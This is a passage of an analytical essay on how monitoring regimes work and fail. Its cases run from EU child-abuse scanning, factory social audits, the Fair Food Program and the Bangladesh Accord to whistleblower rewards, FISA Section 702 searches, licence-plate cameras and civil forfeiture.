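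Reports also fall when companies stop looking for abuse. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) cites NCMEC figures showing that EU reports from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024. Abuse itself is unlikely to have fallen by more than half in a year, and NCMEC attributes the overall drop in reports partly to the spread of end-to-end encryption.

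Opponents say that searching everyone without suspicion is illegal, whatever it finds. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in Parliament, told Rudl that a law allowing mass surveillance would not survive in court. The president of the German Bar Association, Stefan von Raumer, argues that such surveillance is unlawful even when companies do it voluntarily. He wants a judge to order each search, based on concrete suspicion of a particular person (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*).

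They can also point to modest results. Denmark received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases. Austria received 18,276 and identified six children from NCMEC's reports. In 2023 Swedish police had to run a national operation to work through reports they had set aside, some since 2018. Counting identified children leaves out offenders caught and images removed, so the benefit is larger than these numbers suggest, but nobody has measured it well. The Commission itself found the available data "insufficient" to judge whether the scanning is proportionate, according to *Chat control evaluation report*, a critique by Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law.

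The error rates depend heavily on what companies search for. Google's human reviewers rejected only 10 of the 1,834 items that its hash matching flagged in 2024. At Yubo, a social app, moderators took no action on 13% of the cases that its software flagged when searching for new abuse images and *grooming*, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual abuse. Meta's reported error rate of 0.12% is less informative, because it includes only errors that users appealed successfully.

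Even a small error rate produces many false alerts when companies scan billions of items. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material, or one in 370,000. Software that wrongly flagged one innocent item in a thousand would have produced 9.6 million false alerts. Nearly 500 researchers argued in a 2025 open letter, quoted in Muffett's *it is simply not feasible to perform detection*, that scanning hundreds of millions of users for known and new images could not be accurate enough. Google's figures suggest that the researchers are too pessimistic about known images, at least where humans check the matches. Their case is much stronger for new images and grooming.

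Searching only suspects greatly reduces false alarms, but it misses offenders whom nobody suspects yet. Parliament at one stage proposed allowing searches for new images and grooming only after a concrete report about a particular case. The error rates are a good reason to restrict these searches more than searches for known images.

On 26 March 2026 Parliament voted by 311 to 228 against extending the temporary exception, which expired on 3 April. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would keep scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*. In July the EU restored the exception until 3 April 2028, but not for end-to-end encrypted messages.

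Talks on the permanent law were still deadlocked in late November. At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). Parliament wanted to limit searches to known images and specific users, and to require prior approval. The two sides had at least provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages.

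A document leaked on 1 December shows that Ireland, which chairs the EU governments' side of the negotiations, has proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that companies could then scan messages on the device before encrypting them. Nearly 600 scientists have signed a new letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer's *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026). The member states' ambassadors discussed the law on 2 December, and the next talks with Parliament are due on 8 December. If those talks fail, the temporary rules stay in force until April 2028.

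## Workers, crews and citizens as witnesses

A bank can report only what shows up in its records. A supervisor who harasses a fruit picker, or a ship's engineer who pumps oily waste overboard at night, may leave no record, or a false one. Other people often know what happened, but many of them work for whoever broke the rule.

### The audits before Rana Plaza

Clothing brands try to learn about conditions at their suppliers through *social audits*, in which a private firm visits a factory and checks it against a code of conduct. Auditors had visited Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, that housed several garment factories. The building collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people.

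One of the factories, New Wave, made clothes for the Canadian retailer Loblaw on illegally built floors. Doorey (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, recounts that the auditing firm Bureau Veritas reported 30 violations of Loblaw's code there in 2011 and 2012, including New Wave's failure to produce a business licence. The auditors also noted that a seventh storey was under construction. Loblaw didn't follow up on any of the violations. It had chosen a basic audit over one that would have covered the building's structure.

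A few months before the collapse, another firm, TÜV Rheinland, audited a different factory in the building. Its report called the construction quality good, according to ECCHR's *More for show than safety*. ECCHR, a human rights group that filed complaints over the audit, says the report also missed child labour and forced overtime.

Rana Plaza victims and their families sued Loblaw and Bureau Veritas in Canada. The courts held that neither company owed the workers a duty of care (Apparel Insider, *Canadian court dismisses Rana Plaza class action*). Bureau Veritas's lawyers, Agarwal, Beaulne and Schiff (2017), describe its work as "two limited social audits" in *Corporate Social Responsibility and the Rana Plaza Class Action*. The limited scope is a fair point about the auditor, but it doesn't make such audits more useful to the people in the building.

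Cracks appeared the day before the building collapsed, but managers still ordered New Wave's staff inside to finish 24,000 pairs of jeans. People already knew about the danger by then. The workers needed a way to refuse without losing their jobs, which an audit doesn't provide.

### What a scheduled visit can't see

Unlike cracks, which are visible, forced labour can look like ordinary work to a visitor, because a debt, a confiscated passport or a threat may be keeping people there.

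Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) draws on interviews with 20 current or former auditors to explain how factories prepare for audits. Managers coach workers on what to say, keep a second set of books and hide children who work there illegally. Some hire consultants who specialise in passing audits. The auditors usually have a few days at most. One auditor described a much deeper investigation of an Asian manufacturer, of a kind brands rarely pay for. It took 100 staff days, included interviews away from the factory and found several thousand undocumented or irregular workers.

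Figures from the auditing firm ELEVATE suggest how much ordinary audits miss. When it surveyed workers in Bangladesh through a phone app, 30% said they had witnessed or experienced sexual harassment. Over the same period, only 0.18% of its audits reported inhumane treatment of any kind, according to Human Rights Watch's *Social Audit Reforms and Labor Rights Ruse* (2020). The two figures measure different things, and the workers who answered may not be typical. But if the true rate were close to 30%, almost any factory with a few dozen workers would have had a case for auditors to find.

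Better audit teams report more violations. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits in 66 countries, which listed an average of 6.5 violations each. They compared audits of the same factory so that they wouldn't mistake a bad factory for a strict team.

| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
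| The supplier or its agent paid, not the buyer | 8% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| Best-trained member had taken seven more courses | about one more |
| The visit was unannounced | no significant difference |

Nobody repeated these audits independently, so a team that listed more violations may have been fussier rather than more accurate. Even at face value, each effect is about one violation or less, far too small to close the gap in ELEVATE's figures. Unannounced visits made surprisingly little difference, perhaps because a factory with false books and frightened workers is prepared for an audit on any day.

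### The Fair Food Program

The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation in Florida, had reason to distrust audits. Industry auditors once visited local tomato farms and announced that they had "found no slave labor". Later that day, workers escaped through the roof of a truck in which a labour contractor had been locking them at night. The contractor had also been beating and chaining them. They had worked on some of the farms the auditors had visited, according to the Fair Food Standards Council's *2024 State of the Program Report* (2025).

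In 2010 the Coalition launched the Fair Food Program. Fourteen large buyers, including supermarkets and fast food chains, have signed binding agreements to stop buying from any farm the program suspends. Current and former farmworkers teach pickers their rights on the farm during paid hours. A picker who sees a violation can call a hotline at any hour and reach an investigator from the Council, which monitors the program. The Council also audits the farms and interviews at least half of the workers present, because new workers may not trust the hotline yet and no picker can see the whole payroll.

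The program's rule on buckets shows how witnesses can reveal abuses that records miss. Supervisors used to make tomato pickers heap extra fruit on top of a full bucket, which added up to another whole unpaid bucket for every eight to ten they filled. An auditor who compared the payroll with the number of buckets would have found nothing wrong, but every picker in the field knew. The Council says the practice had nearly disappeared by the 2016–17 season.

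By the 2023–24 season the hotline had received 3,919 complaints from workers on participating farms. The Council resolved 54% of complaints in under two weeks and 73% in under a month. It had conducted 40,860 worker interviews and recovered about $639,000 in wages. Farms had disciplined 61 supervisors for sexual harassment, and 24 of them lost their jobs and are barred from working on any farm in the program. The average compliance score rises from 54 out of 100 for new farms to 95 for those that have belonged longest.

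These figures come from the program itself, which has no comparison group. Farms that quit or get suspended may drop out of the later averages, which would raise the scores even if no farm improved. A rise in complaints can mean more abuse or more trust. The Council also publishes bad results, which makes me less suspicious of its figures. The share of farms that handled injuries and illness properly, or fixed small problems promptly, fell from 94% to 59% in 2021–22, partly because new farms had joined.

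The threat of losing buyers also works only on farms that sell to the 14 companies. The US supermarket chain Kroger has refused to join them. The Coalition says the US Department of Labor identified Kroger as a buyer of watermelons picked by victims of forced labour (*The human rights crisis in Kroger's supply chain*, Columbus Free Press, 2026).

### The Bangladesh Accord

Workers can report a threat or a crack, but it takes an engineer to judge whether a pillar will hold. After Rana Plaza, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract that the unions could enforce through arbitration. Independent engineers inspected each factory's structure, wiring and fire exits. The Accord published their reports with the factory's name and deadlines for repairs. Brands had to make sure factories could afford the repairs, and had to stop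 buying from those that refused to make them. Workers could report hazards between inspections and refuse to enter a building they reasonably believed was unsafe.

The engineers inspected more than 1,600 factories. When the first contract ended in 2018, the Accord counted roughly 85% of the hazards from the initial inspections as repaired. This is firmer evidence than a compliance score, because repairs such as a new fire door are visible and outsiders could compare the published report with the building. But the Accord lacked a comparison group, other inspection programmes were running in Bangladesh at the same time, and a count of repairs doesn't show how many deaths they prevented.

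The Accord also missed dangers outside its scope. In 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory it covered, and killed more than ten people. The Accord's engineers had not been checking boilers, and it began a trial of boiler checks after the explosion. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Failing workers by design* reports that over 40 of the problems the Accord had found at the factory were still uncorrected in August 2016, and that a social audit by TÜV Rheinland never mentioned the Accord's public findings.

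The Accord relies mainly on engineers and the Fair Food Program mainly on workers, which suits the hazards each addresses. In both programs, the buyers have bound themselves in advance to act on the monitors' findings. Loblaw had made no such commitment when it received its list of 30 violations.

### Paying ship crews to report

Water mixed with oil collects in a cargo ship's engine room, and international rules generally allow the crew to discharge it only after treatment has cut the oil to 15 parts per million. The crew must record each discharge in an oil record book. Treatment takes time and money, so some engineers bypass it with a "magic pipe" and write false entries in the book. They can remove the pipe before the ship reaches port.

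The US Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships lets a court award up to half of a fine to people whose information led to the conviction. The US usually can't prosecute a foreign ship for dumping on the high seas, but it can prosecute those who bring a false record book into a US port. In 2013 a newly hired engineer on the cruise ship *Caribbean Princess* reported a "magic pipe", a bypass used to dump oily waste illegally. The ship's operator later agreed to pay $40 million, and the court awarded the engineer $1 million. The award was far below half because it could come only from the part of the penalty imposed under this Act, and the judge decides the share.

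A whistleblower's reward has to make up for lost earnings. Suppose an engineer earns $30,000 a year and expects shipping companies to refuse to hire whistleblowers for five years. Reporting would then cost the engineer $150,000. If the chance of a conviction is 40%, the reward must exceed $375,000. A reward of half the fine would be enough if the fine were $1 million, but not if it were $500,000. Employees of AI companies who see a safety rule broken may face a similar calculation.

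Rewards can also encourage bad behaviour. A sailor who would earn nothing by telling the company about a magic pipe may earn a large reward by waiting until the ship reaches a US port, and the dumping goes on in the meantime. A sailor could even fit a pipe and photograph it, so investigators look for physical evidence, such as oil inside the pipe or tank levels that don't match the record book. Paying only after a conviction also protects the innocent, but it makes the reward slow and uncertain, and witnesses may have to spend months ashore waiting for the case. The convictions show that rewards produce cases, but not how much dumping the rewards prevent, because nobody knows how much goes undetected.

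### Public and private complaints in China

Unlike crew members who report their ship, citizens who report a nearby factory don't risk their next job at sea, but the regulator may ignore them. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2022), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, tested what makes regulators respond to citizens. Their experiment covered 24,620 Chinese plants that produce more than three-quarters of the country's industrial emissions. Hourly readings from the plants' chimney and wastewater monitors are public, yet more than a third of the plants exceeded pollution limits in 2019.

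From May to December 2020, the researchers checked the readings every day. They had randomly assigned each plant to a group that determined how volunteers would respond if it broke a limit. For some plants, volunteers complained privately by contacting the regulator or phoning the plant. For others, they posted nearly the same words on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and tagged the local regulator.

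| Group | Share of plants | Violations, compared with no complaint |
|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 1/7 | – |
| Private complaint | 5/7 | 24% lower |
| Public complaint | 1/7 | 62% lower |

Public complaints also cut sulphur dioxide concentrations in plants' emissions by 12.2% and chemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, by 3.7%. Private complaints had much smaller effects on emissions, which could have been due to chance.

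Local officials told the researchers that they worried about public anger, because several environmental directors had lost their jobs over it. To test this explanation, the researchers paid a company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the public posts. Regulators replied to about 40% more of these posts, and documented on-site investigations rose by nearly 65%. Threatening in a private message to tell higher authorities had no clear effect.

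To test whether regulators had moved inspectors from other plants to the ones that drew complaints, the researchers made 95% of plants eligible for complaints in some cities and 70% in others. Plants in the no-complaint group did no worse in the 95% cities, and sulphur dioxide in the air there was about 3.5% lower, though that estimate is imprecise.

This is the strongest evidence in this area, since it comes from a large randomised trial. But the volunteers were using official data, not reporting what they had seen, so the experiment shows the effect of public pressure on a regulator that already has the facts. Ordinary complaints are much vaguer. Other citizens filed about 272,000 complaints during the experiment, most of them about things like bad smells or dirty water, with no named source. Only 5,478 concerned violations by the plants in the study.

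If ten purchased likes can bring inspectors to a plant that has broken the rules, a competitor could try buying likes to support a false accusation. To guard against false accusations, the researchers had 12 graduate students check all 12,596 violations that their software flagged, and 5,366 remained. Many of the flagged readings were high only because the monitor had kept running after production stopped. The checking took each student four to five hours a day.

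### Retaliation, false reports and fear

Witnesses take a greater risk than auditors. At a tomato farm in Tennessee, workers complained to the US Department of Labor about their conditions. The owners responded by storming the workers' housing with guns, taking their phones and forcing them onto a bus with orders to return to Mexico, according to the Fair Food Standards Council. The owners also falsely accused one worker of aggravated assault, so the monitored party can make false accusations too. Foreign farmworkers are especially exposed to retaliation because their US visas tie them to one employer.

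Confidential channels reduce this risk, but the accused can often guess the witness's name. If only three people were in the engine room, the captain will soon work out who talked. Interviewing half of a farm's workers protects them better than interviewing two, because a supervisor can't tell who said what. Investigators may still have to leave out details that would identify a witness, and the accused then can't respond to them properly. In some places no channel is safe. Five auditing firms refused to inspect for labour abuses in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the state represses Uyghurs. An auditor told Human Rights Watch that the authorities there tracked every email and movement. Refusing protects workers from dangerous interviews but leaves the abuse undocumented.

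Limiting a reporting system to **a narrow subject** keeps it from turning into general surveillance. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had roughly 190,000 unofficial informers in 1989, about one for every 90 people. They reported on the opinions and private lives of colleagues, friends and sometimes spouses, who couldn't see the reports or correct them. Almost anything could go in a file, so people had reason to be careful about what they said to everyone. A hotline that takes only reports of unpaid wages and harassment gives workers who have done neither much less to fear. But a narrow hotline will also turn away some serious warnings, much as the Accord's engineers did not inspect the boilers.

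Requiring **corroboration** protects people from a single liar, but it can greatly reduce the share of violations that are caught. Suppose three workers see a supervisor harass someone, and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. If one report is enough to act on, the monitor catches the supervisor 66% of the time. If the monitor needs two, that falls to 22%. Now suppose the supervisor is innocent and each worker has a 2% chance of making a false accusation. Requiring two reports cuts the risk of a wrongful finding from about 6% to 0.1%, if the workers don't conspire.

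A monitor can avoid much of this loss by requiring more evidence for more serious steps. One report can be enough for a discreet visit or a look at the payroll, while dismissing a supervisor or suspending a farm should require more. Penalties can vary too. In the Fair Food Program's discrimination cases, 28 supervisors received written warnings and eight lost their jobs. A mistaken warning does less harm than a mistaken dismissal, so a monitor can issue a warning on weaker evidence.

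## Legal limits on those who monitor

A private hotline can accept only reports of unpaid wages and harassment, but officials who can force their way into a building or read private messages need limits they can't waive. Most of these limits come from law. Some apply before an official enters or searches, some govern what happens to the information afterwards, and some help people the monitor has wronged.

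### Entering a home or business

In the 1960s San Francisco prosecuted Roland Camara, a tenant, for refusing to let housing inspectors into his flat without a warrant. The US Supreme Court ruled in his favor in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), but made inspection warrants easier to get than criminal ones. For a criminal search, police must show a judge *probable cause*, meaning specific facts that make it likely they will find evidence of a crime in that place. A housing inspector only has to show that a reasonable general plan covers the building, for example because it is old or nobody has inspected it for years.

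The Court had two main reasons for setting a lower standard. Faulty wiring can't be seen from the street, so if inspectors needed evidence about a particular flat, they could hardly inspect any. An inspection is also less intrusive than a criminal search, because the inspector is checking the wiring, not looking for evidence against the tenant. The warrant still lets the tenant confirm that the inspector is genuine and see how far the inspection may go, and it means that someone other than the inspector decides which homes are inspected.

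*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) applied this to workplace safety. An inspector turned up at an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm that no one had complained about, and the owner sent him away. The Court held that the agency needed a warrant, which it could get by showing that it had picked the firm under a plan based on neutral criteria, such as how many people work in each industry. The agency can apply without telling the firm, so it can still make surprise visits. Such a plan can use a random draw or a risk score. But a judge who reads the plan can't easily tell whether officials followed it, and in Toamasina's customs office the draw was neutral only on paper.

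Some businesses get less protection. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen cars. The Court allowed this because junkyards are a *closely regulated* industry, whose owners know to expect inspections. It set three conditions: the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, inspections without warrants must be necessary, and the law must limit their time, place and scope. Justice Brennan dissented, arguing that the police were really looking for evidence of crime and had used the inspection law to avoid getting a criminal warrant.

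*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) kept the exception for closely regulated industries narrow. A city law required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The city wanted to deter crimes such as prostitution, and Justice Scalia's dissent pointed out that motels also attract human traffickers. The majority still struck down the law, because hotel owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they had to obey it. It noted that the Court had recognised only four such industries: alcohol, guns, mining and junkyards. Lawmakers therefore can't assume that a new field such as AI development would qualify.

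| Type of search | What officials must show | Who can check it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal search | Specific facts pointing to evidence of a crime in that place | A judge |
| Routine inspection, if the owner refuses | A neutral plan that covers the place, or specific evidence of a violation | A judge |
| Closely regulated industry | A law that limits time, place and scope | Nobody |
| Business records such as hotel registers | A lawful demand for relevant records | A neutral decision-maker, if the owner objects |

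### Searching data the state already holds

A warrant to enter does little to control what officials later do with the information they collect. The best public record of those later controls concerns Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). From 2008 it let intelligence agencies compel American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the agencies' general procedures once a year, but no judge approves the individual targets.

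The agencies are not allowed to target Americans, but they collect Americans' messages to anyone they do target. If a student in Chicago emails a targeted engineer abroad and the FBI receives a copy, an agent can find the email by searching for the student's name, without a warrant. The FBI gets data on only about 3% of the targets, but it is also a police force, so what it finds can lead to a prosecution.

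The main limit on these searches is their purpose. An agent must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design it to avoid retrieving unrelated material. The Department of Justice (DOJ) Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) describes how lawyers from the DOJ's National Security Division, which is separate from the FBI, discovered that many agents weren't following these rules. The lawyers regularly reviewed samples of past searches, and from about 2016 they found a growing number of violations. The court's rules required them to report every violation, and in 2018 the court held that the FBI's practices violated both the statute and the Constitution.

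The violations continued. In 2020 and 2021 the lawyers found improper searches for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, for suspects in the attack on the US Capitol, for members of Congress and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

Much of this seems to have been carelessness. A "batch" tool let an agent search thousands of names with a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of violations. The software also searched the Section 702 data unless the agent remembered to exclude it, because its designers didn't want agents to miss a threat. Still, even careless searches expose protesters and political donors, whom a government might want to spy on for political reasons.

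The FBI changed its rules several times starting in 2021, and a 2024 law made many of the changes mandatory. Each annual count below covers December to November. The counts come from the inspector general's report and, for 2025, from ODNI.

| Year | FBI searches for Americans | Main changes during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | – |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Section 702 data excluded by default; a lawyer must approve batches of 100 or more; agents must write out their reasons |
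| 2022 | 119,383 | The deputy director must approve searches for politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties for repeated negligence; a lawyer must approve every batch |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Approval before every search for an American, and an audit after it |
| 2025 | 7,413 | – |

The 2021 figure is misleadingly high because most of the increase came from batch searches related to a single investigation of foreign hackers. Searches still fell by more than 99% from 2020 to 2024, then rose by a third in 2025.

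The error rate fell too. Of the searches the lawyers reviewed, 9.4% failed the legal test in 2021, 3.1% in 2022 and under 1% in the year after the 2024 law. The earlier rates come from samples of field offices and may not represent the whole FBI. In that last year the lawyers reviewed about 9,089 searches labelled as searches for Americans, and 68 failed. Of those, 37 were typing errors and only 18 lacked a good enough factual basis. The number of searches fell far more than the error rate, so the FBI reduced improper searches mainly by searching less.

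Rules limiting the purpose of searches did little when nobody enforced them. In 2018 Congress required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches meant only to find evidence of ordinary crimes, but the FBI never applied for one. When it reported that it had made no such searches for information about Americans over three months, the court said this "strains credulity". The 2024 law banned such searches with narrow exceptions, and the software now blocks them. DOJ has found no improper ones since.

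Lawmakers can also expand the permitted purposes. Congress added drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence in 2024, and the National Security Agency (NSA) now checks foreigners who apply to travel to the US for links to drug trafficking as well as terrorism. This isn't misuse, because Congress voted for the change openly, but someone who accepted the system as a defence against terrorism might not have accepted the expanded version.

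### Where licence-plate cameras led

Licence-plate cameras show function creep more clearly. A camera photographs each passing car, and software reads the plate and compares it with a list of wanted vehicles. Police usually justify the cameras as a way to find stolen cars and missing children and to investigate trafficking. But the system typically also stores the time and place of each photograph, even when the car isn't on the list, and many American police forces let other forces search these records.

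The records have served quite different purposes:

- **Stalking.** The police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, used the cameras 228 times in 2023 to track his former girlfriend and her new partner.
- **Abortion.** In May 2025 a sheriff's office in Texas searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman, and gave as its reason that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said that her family feared for her safety, but later records showed that deputies had opened a death investigation into the fetus.
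- **Immigration.** The technology news site 404 Media reported in 2025 that local police had run more than 4,000 searches for federal agencies or with an apparent immigration purpose.
- **Religion.** In 2010 residents of Birmingham, England, discovered that about 200 cameras in two largely Muslim areas, many of them plate readers, had been paid for from counter-terrorism funds. Officials had presented them as a measure against ordinary crime. After protests, the police apologised and removed them.

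In Birmingham, the announced purpose was misleading from the start. The American cases are better examples of function creep, because the records already existed and each new use required almost no additional resources.

A short **retention** period limits the misuse of license plate records, whatever officials intend. California's state auditor reported in 2020 that Los Angeles police were storing 320 million plate images, and that 99.9% showed vehicles that were not on a wanted list at the time. New Hampshire requires police to delete a plate within three minutes unless it matches a list. Police can still spot a stolen car as it passes a camera, but a jealous police chief can't look up where somebody drove last month. The rule also prevents detectives from looking up earlier movements when a murder victim is found a day later. Many departments compromise by keeping records for 30 days,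 which preserves most of their value to detectives but would still let someone trace a person's recent movements.

Limits on **sharing** can hide a name while letting other useful information through. When the NSA circulates a report based on Section 702 data, it normally replaces an American's name with a general description, and another agency has to ask for the name. In 2025 the NSA revealed 24,487 identities on request, up from 12,873 the year before. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about attempts to hack critical infrastructure, where the names may well have belonged to the victims. Los Angeles and the Texas sheriff's office had no equivalent step, since a plate search leads directly to a specific car.

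### Logs of who looked at what

A log can show who misused a database if it records every search and someone reads it. The Texas search became public because journalists obtained the logs, where an officer had typed the reason for the search. An officer who wanted to hide the reason could have typed something vague, such as "investigation".

The FBI learned that the wording of these rules matters. In 2019 it began asking agents to justify searches for information about Americans, but let them pick a reason from a menu. The court doubted that this made agents think about their reasons, and from late 2021 they had to write out the facts that justified each search. Some then found ways to see the results without entering a reason, so in 2023 the FBI began requiring the reason before the search ran.

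Its log was also incomplete. Since 2014 the FBI's main search system had included a filter that let agents pick a person from a list of people in contact with a target and read that person's messages. The system didn't record these as searches, so agents needed neither a reason nor approval. The National Security Division's lawyers, who have no access to the system, learned of the filter in August 2024. The FBI switched it off early in 2025 and restored it once the system could record its use.

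Observers disagree about how much harm the filter did. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits, says that it led the FBI to violate the 2024 law systematically. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) describes the privacy risk as minimal, because the filter nearly always showed part of what the agent's original search had already found. That is a good argument that agents could see little extra information. But picking one American out of a target's contacts is a more personal intrusion than reading the target's messages, and nobody can check how often it happened.

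The audits also depend on labels. DOJ reviews every search that an agent labels as a search for an American, but only samples the rest. The full audit therefore misses any search for an American that an agent mislabels, a weakness it shares with Toamasina's draw. In one set of reviews after the 2024 law, 64 of 10,667 searches labelled as not for Americans (0.6%) were in fact for Americans. That is much better than in 2021, when the lawyers found over 60,000 labelling errors. Cryptographic logs can make records hard to alter, but they can't include a search that the system never recorded.

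### Outside review

Almost everything known about the FBI's improper searches comes from people outside the FBI, and self-reporting works less well. GAO (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, looked at FBI "assessments", inquiries that agents can open on little evidence. It found that the FBI relies on staff to report their own breaches and thinks some go unreported. DOJ reviews a sample of the national security assessments at each field office only about every four years.

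Several of the reviewers have become weaker. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board should have five members, but President Trump removed three in January 2025 and it now has one. It can't hold a valid vote, so its staff published the 2026 report without one. The FBI's audit office had three employees and three contractors on national security work during the inspector general's review, with more than a dozen posts vacant. In 2025 the FBI moved the office into another division and abolished the senior post that led it. The 2024 law required an audit of every search for an American, but only until 20 April 2026 at the latest.

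Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but existing court orders remain valid until they run out, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). Some members of both parties want to renew the law through the annual defence bill. Civil liberties groups object to that route and want agents to get a court order before they search the collected data for an American. By 18 November, Congress had not decided whether the bill would include the renewal, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

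The court still supervises the searches, but much of its work is secret. CyberScoop reported that in March 2026 the court found major compliance problems, and that DOJ appealed because the ruling blocked certain tools for analysing communications. According to The American Prospect (2026), the court ordered agencies to rebuild their filter tools to comply with the rules on searching for Americans. The opinion was still secret in early December. The favourable error rates predate this ruling, so it is hard to know whether they still hold.

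Britain involves judges earlier. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister signs a warrant for intercepting communications, and a senior judge called a Judicial Commissioner must approve it before it takes effect, an arrangement known as the "double lock". In urgent cases, the judge can decide up to three working days later. If agencies have already intercepted communications in bulk, they generally need a separate warrant with both approvals to read those of someone known to be in Britain.

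The British system is close to what the American reformers want, and British intelligence agencies have kept working under it. But its test is easier to pass. The agency must show that the search is necessary and proportionate, rather than that it has probable cause, and the judge reviews the minister's decision rather than making a new one.

A judge also depends on what the agency discloses. MI5, the domestic intelligence service, stored intercepted data for years without proper controls on copying and deletion, and didn't tell the ministers and judges who were approving its warrants. After MI5 disclosed this in 2019, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who leads the judges, called its handling of the data "undoubtedly unlawful". Requiring both a minister and a judge to approve each warrant had added little protection because both relied on the same false assurances. The Commissioner's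 inspectors can visit the agencies and examine their systems, which gives Britain a better chance of catching such failures than the approvals alone.

### Remedies for people the monitor has wronged

People rarely sue over a search they don't know about. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Section 702 from lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they couldn't show that the government was intercepting their messages. The government must tell defendants when it plans to use certain FISA information against them, but it did so in only six criminal proceedings in 2025.

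Even a defendant who shows that a search was unlawful may not get the evidence excluded. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal judge in New York ruled in December 2024 that the FBI had needed a warrant to search for the defendant's messages. She still allowed the evidence because the agents had reasonably believed they were acting lawfully.

Britain makes it easier to complain. Anyone who reasonably suspects unlawful surveillance can go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can examine secret evidence itself. Two campaign groups brought the MI5 case there, and in 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5 had broken the law for years.

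The FBI also disciplines its own staff. An agent who negligently runs an improper search loses access until retrained, and a third mistake within two years can end that access permanently. These penalties may prevent later improper searches, but they give no remedy to the person whose messages the agent has already read.

### When an agency keeps what it seizes

Legal limits work poorly if an agency profits from breaking them. Under *civil forfeiture*, American police can seize cash or a car they suspect is linked to a crime, and the government can keep it without convicting the owner. In many states, most or all of the proceeds go to police and prosecutors. Federal agencies can also give local police who help with a case up to 80% of the proceeds, which lets those police get around stricter state laws.

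Letting police keep the cash they seize changes what they look for. Drugs tended to travel east through Tennessee on Interstate 40, and the cash from their sale travelled back west. A Nashville television station found in 2011 that drug squads made about ten times as many stops on the westbound side. The squads paid their salaries from seized cash and earned nothing from seizing drugs. In Tenaha, Texas, police stopped mostly Black drivers and extorted money from some of them for an official budget, threatening them with criminal charges or the loss of their children unless they signed it over.

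Baicker and Jacobson, in *Finders Keepers* (2007), found that police seized more where they could keep a larger share of what they took. They also found that local governments responded by cutting police budgets, so departments came to depend on seizures.

Owners often don't contest seizures. The Institute for Justice, a legal group that campaigns against forfeiture, put the median seizure across 21 states at $1,276 and the cost of a lawyer in a simple case at about $3,000. At those figures, an owner who was certain to win would still lose about $1,700 unless the state repaid the legal fees.

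New Mexico abolished civil forfeiture in 2015 and now sends the proceeds of criminal forfeiture to the state's general fund. The Institute for Justice compared New Mexico with neighbouring states and found no rise in crime. Evidence from one state is weak, and the institute takes a side in the debate, but police who say they need the money to fight crime should be able to show that losing it had some effect.

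### What the limits cost, and which ones work

The main objection to these safeguards is that they slow investigations. FBI staff told the inspector general that approval for a sensitive search could take weeks or months. Some described "audit fatigue" and said colleagues feared "FISA jail", their name for the penalties. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board takes seriously the risk that agents will avoid proper searches and miss a threat.

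This could be a serious drawback, but the evidence for it is thin. Nobody has studied why searches fell. None of the agents who ran searches told the inspector general that they were reluctant themselves, though they had heard of others who were. Much of the early fall came from changing the default, which mostly stopped searches that agents hadn't meant to run. Sensitive searches rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, so the approval process doesn't seem to have deterred everyone. Agents can also skip prior approval when someone's life is in danger.

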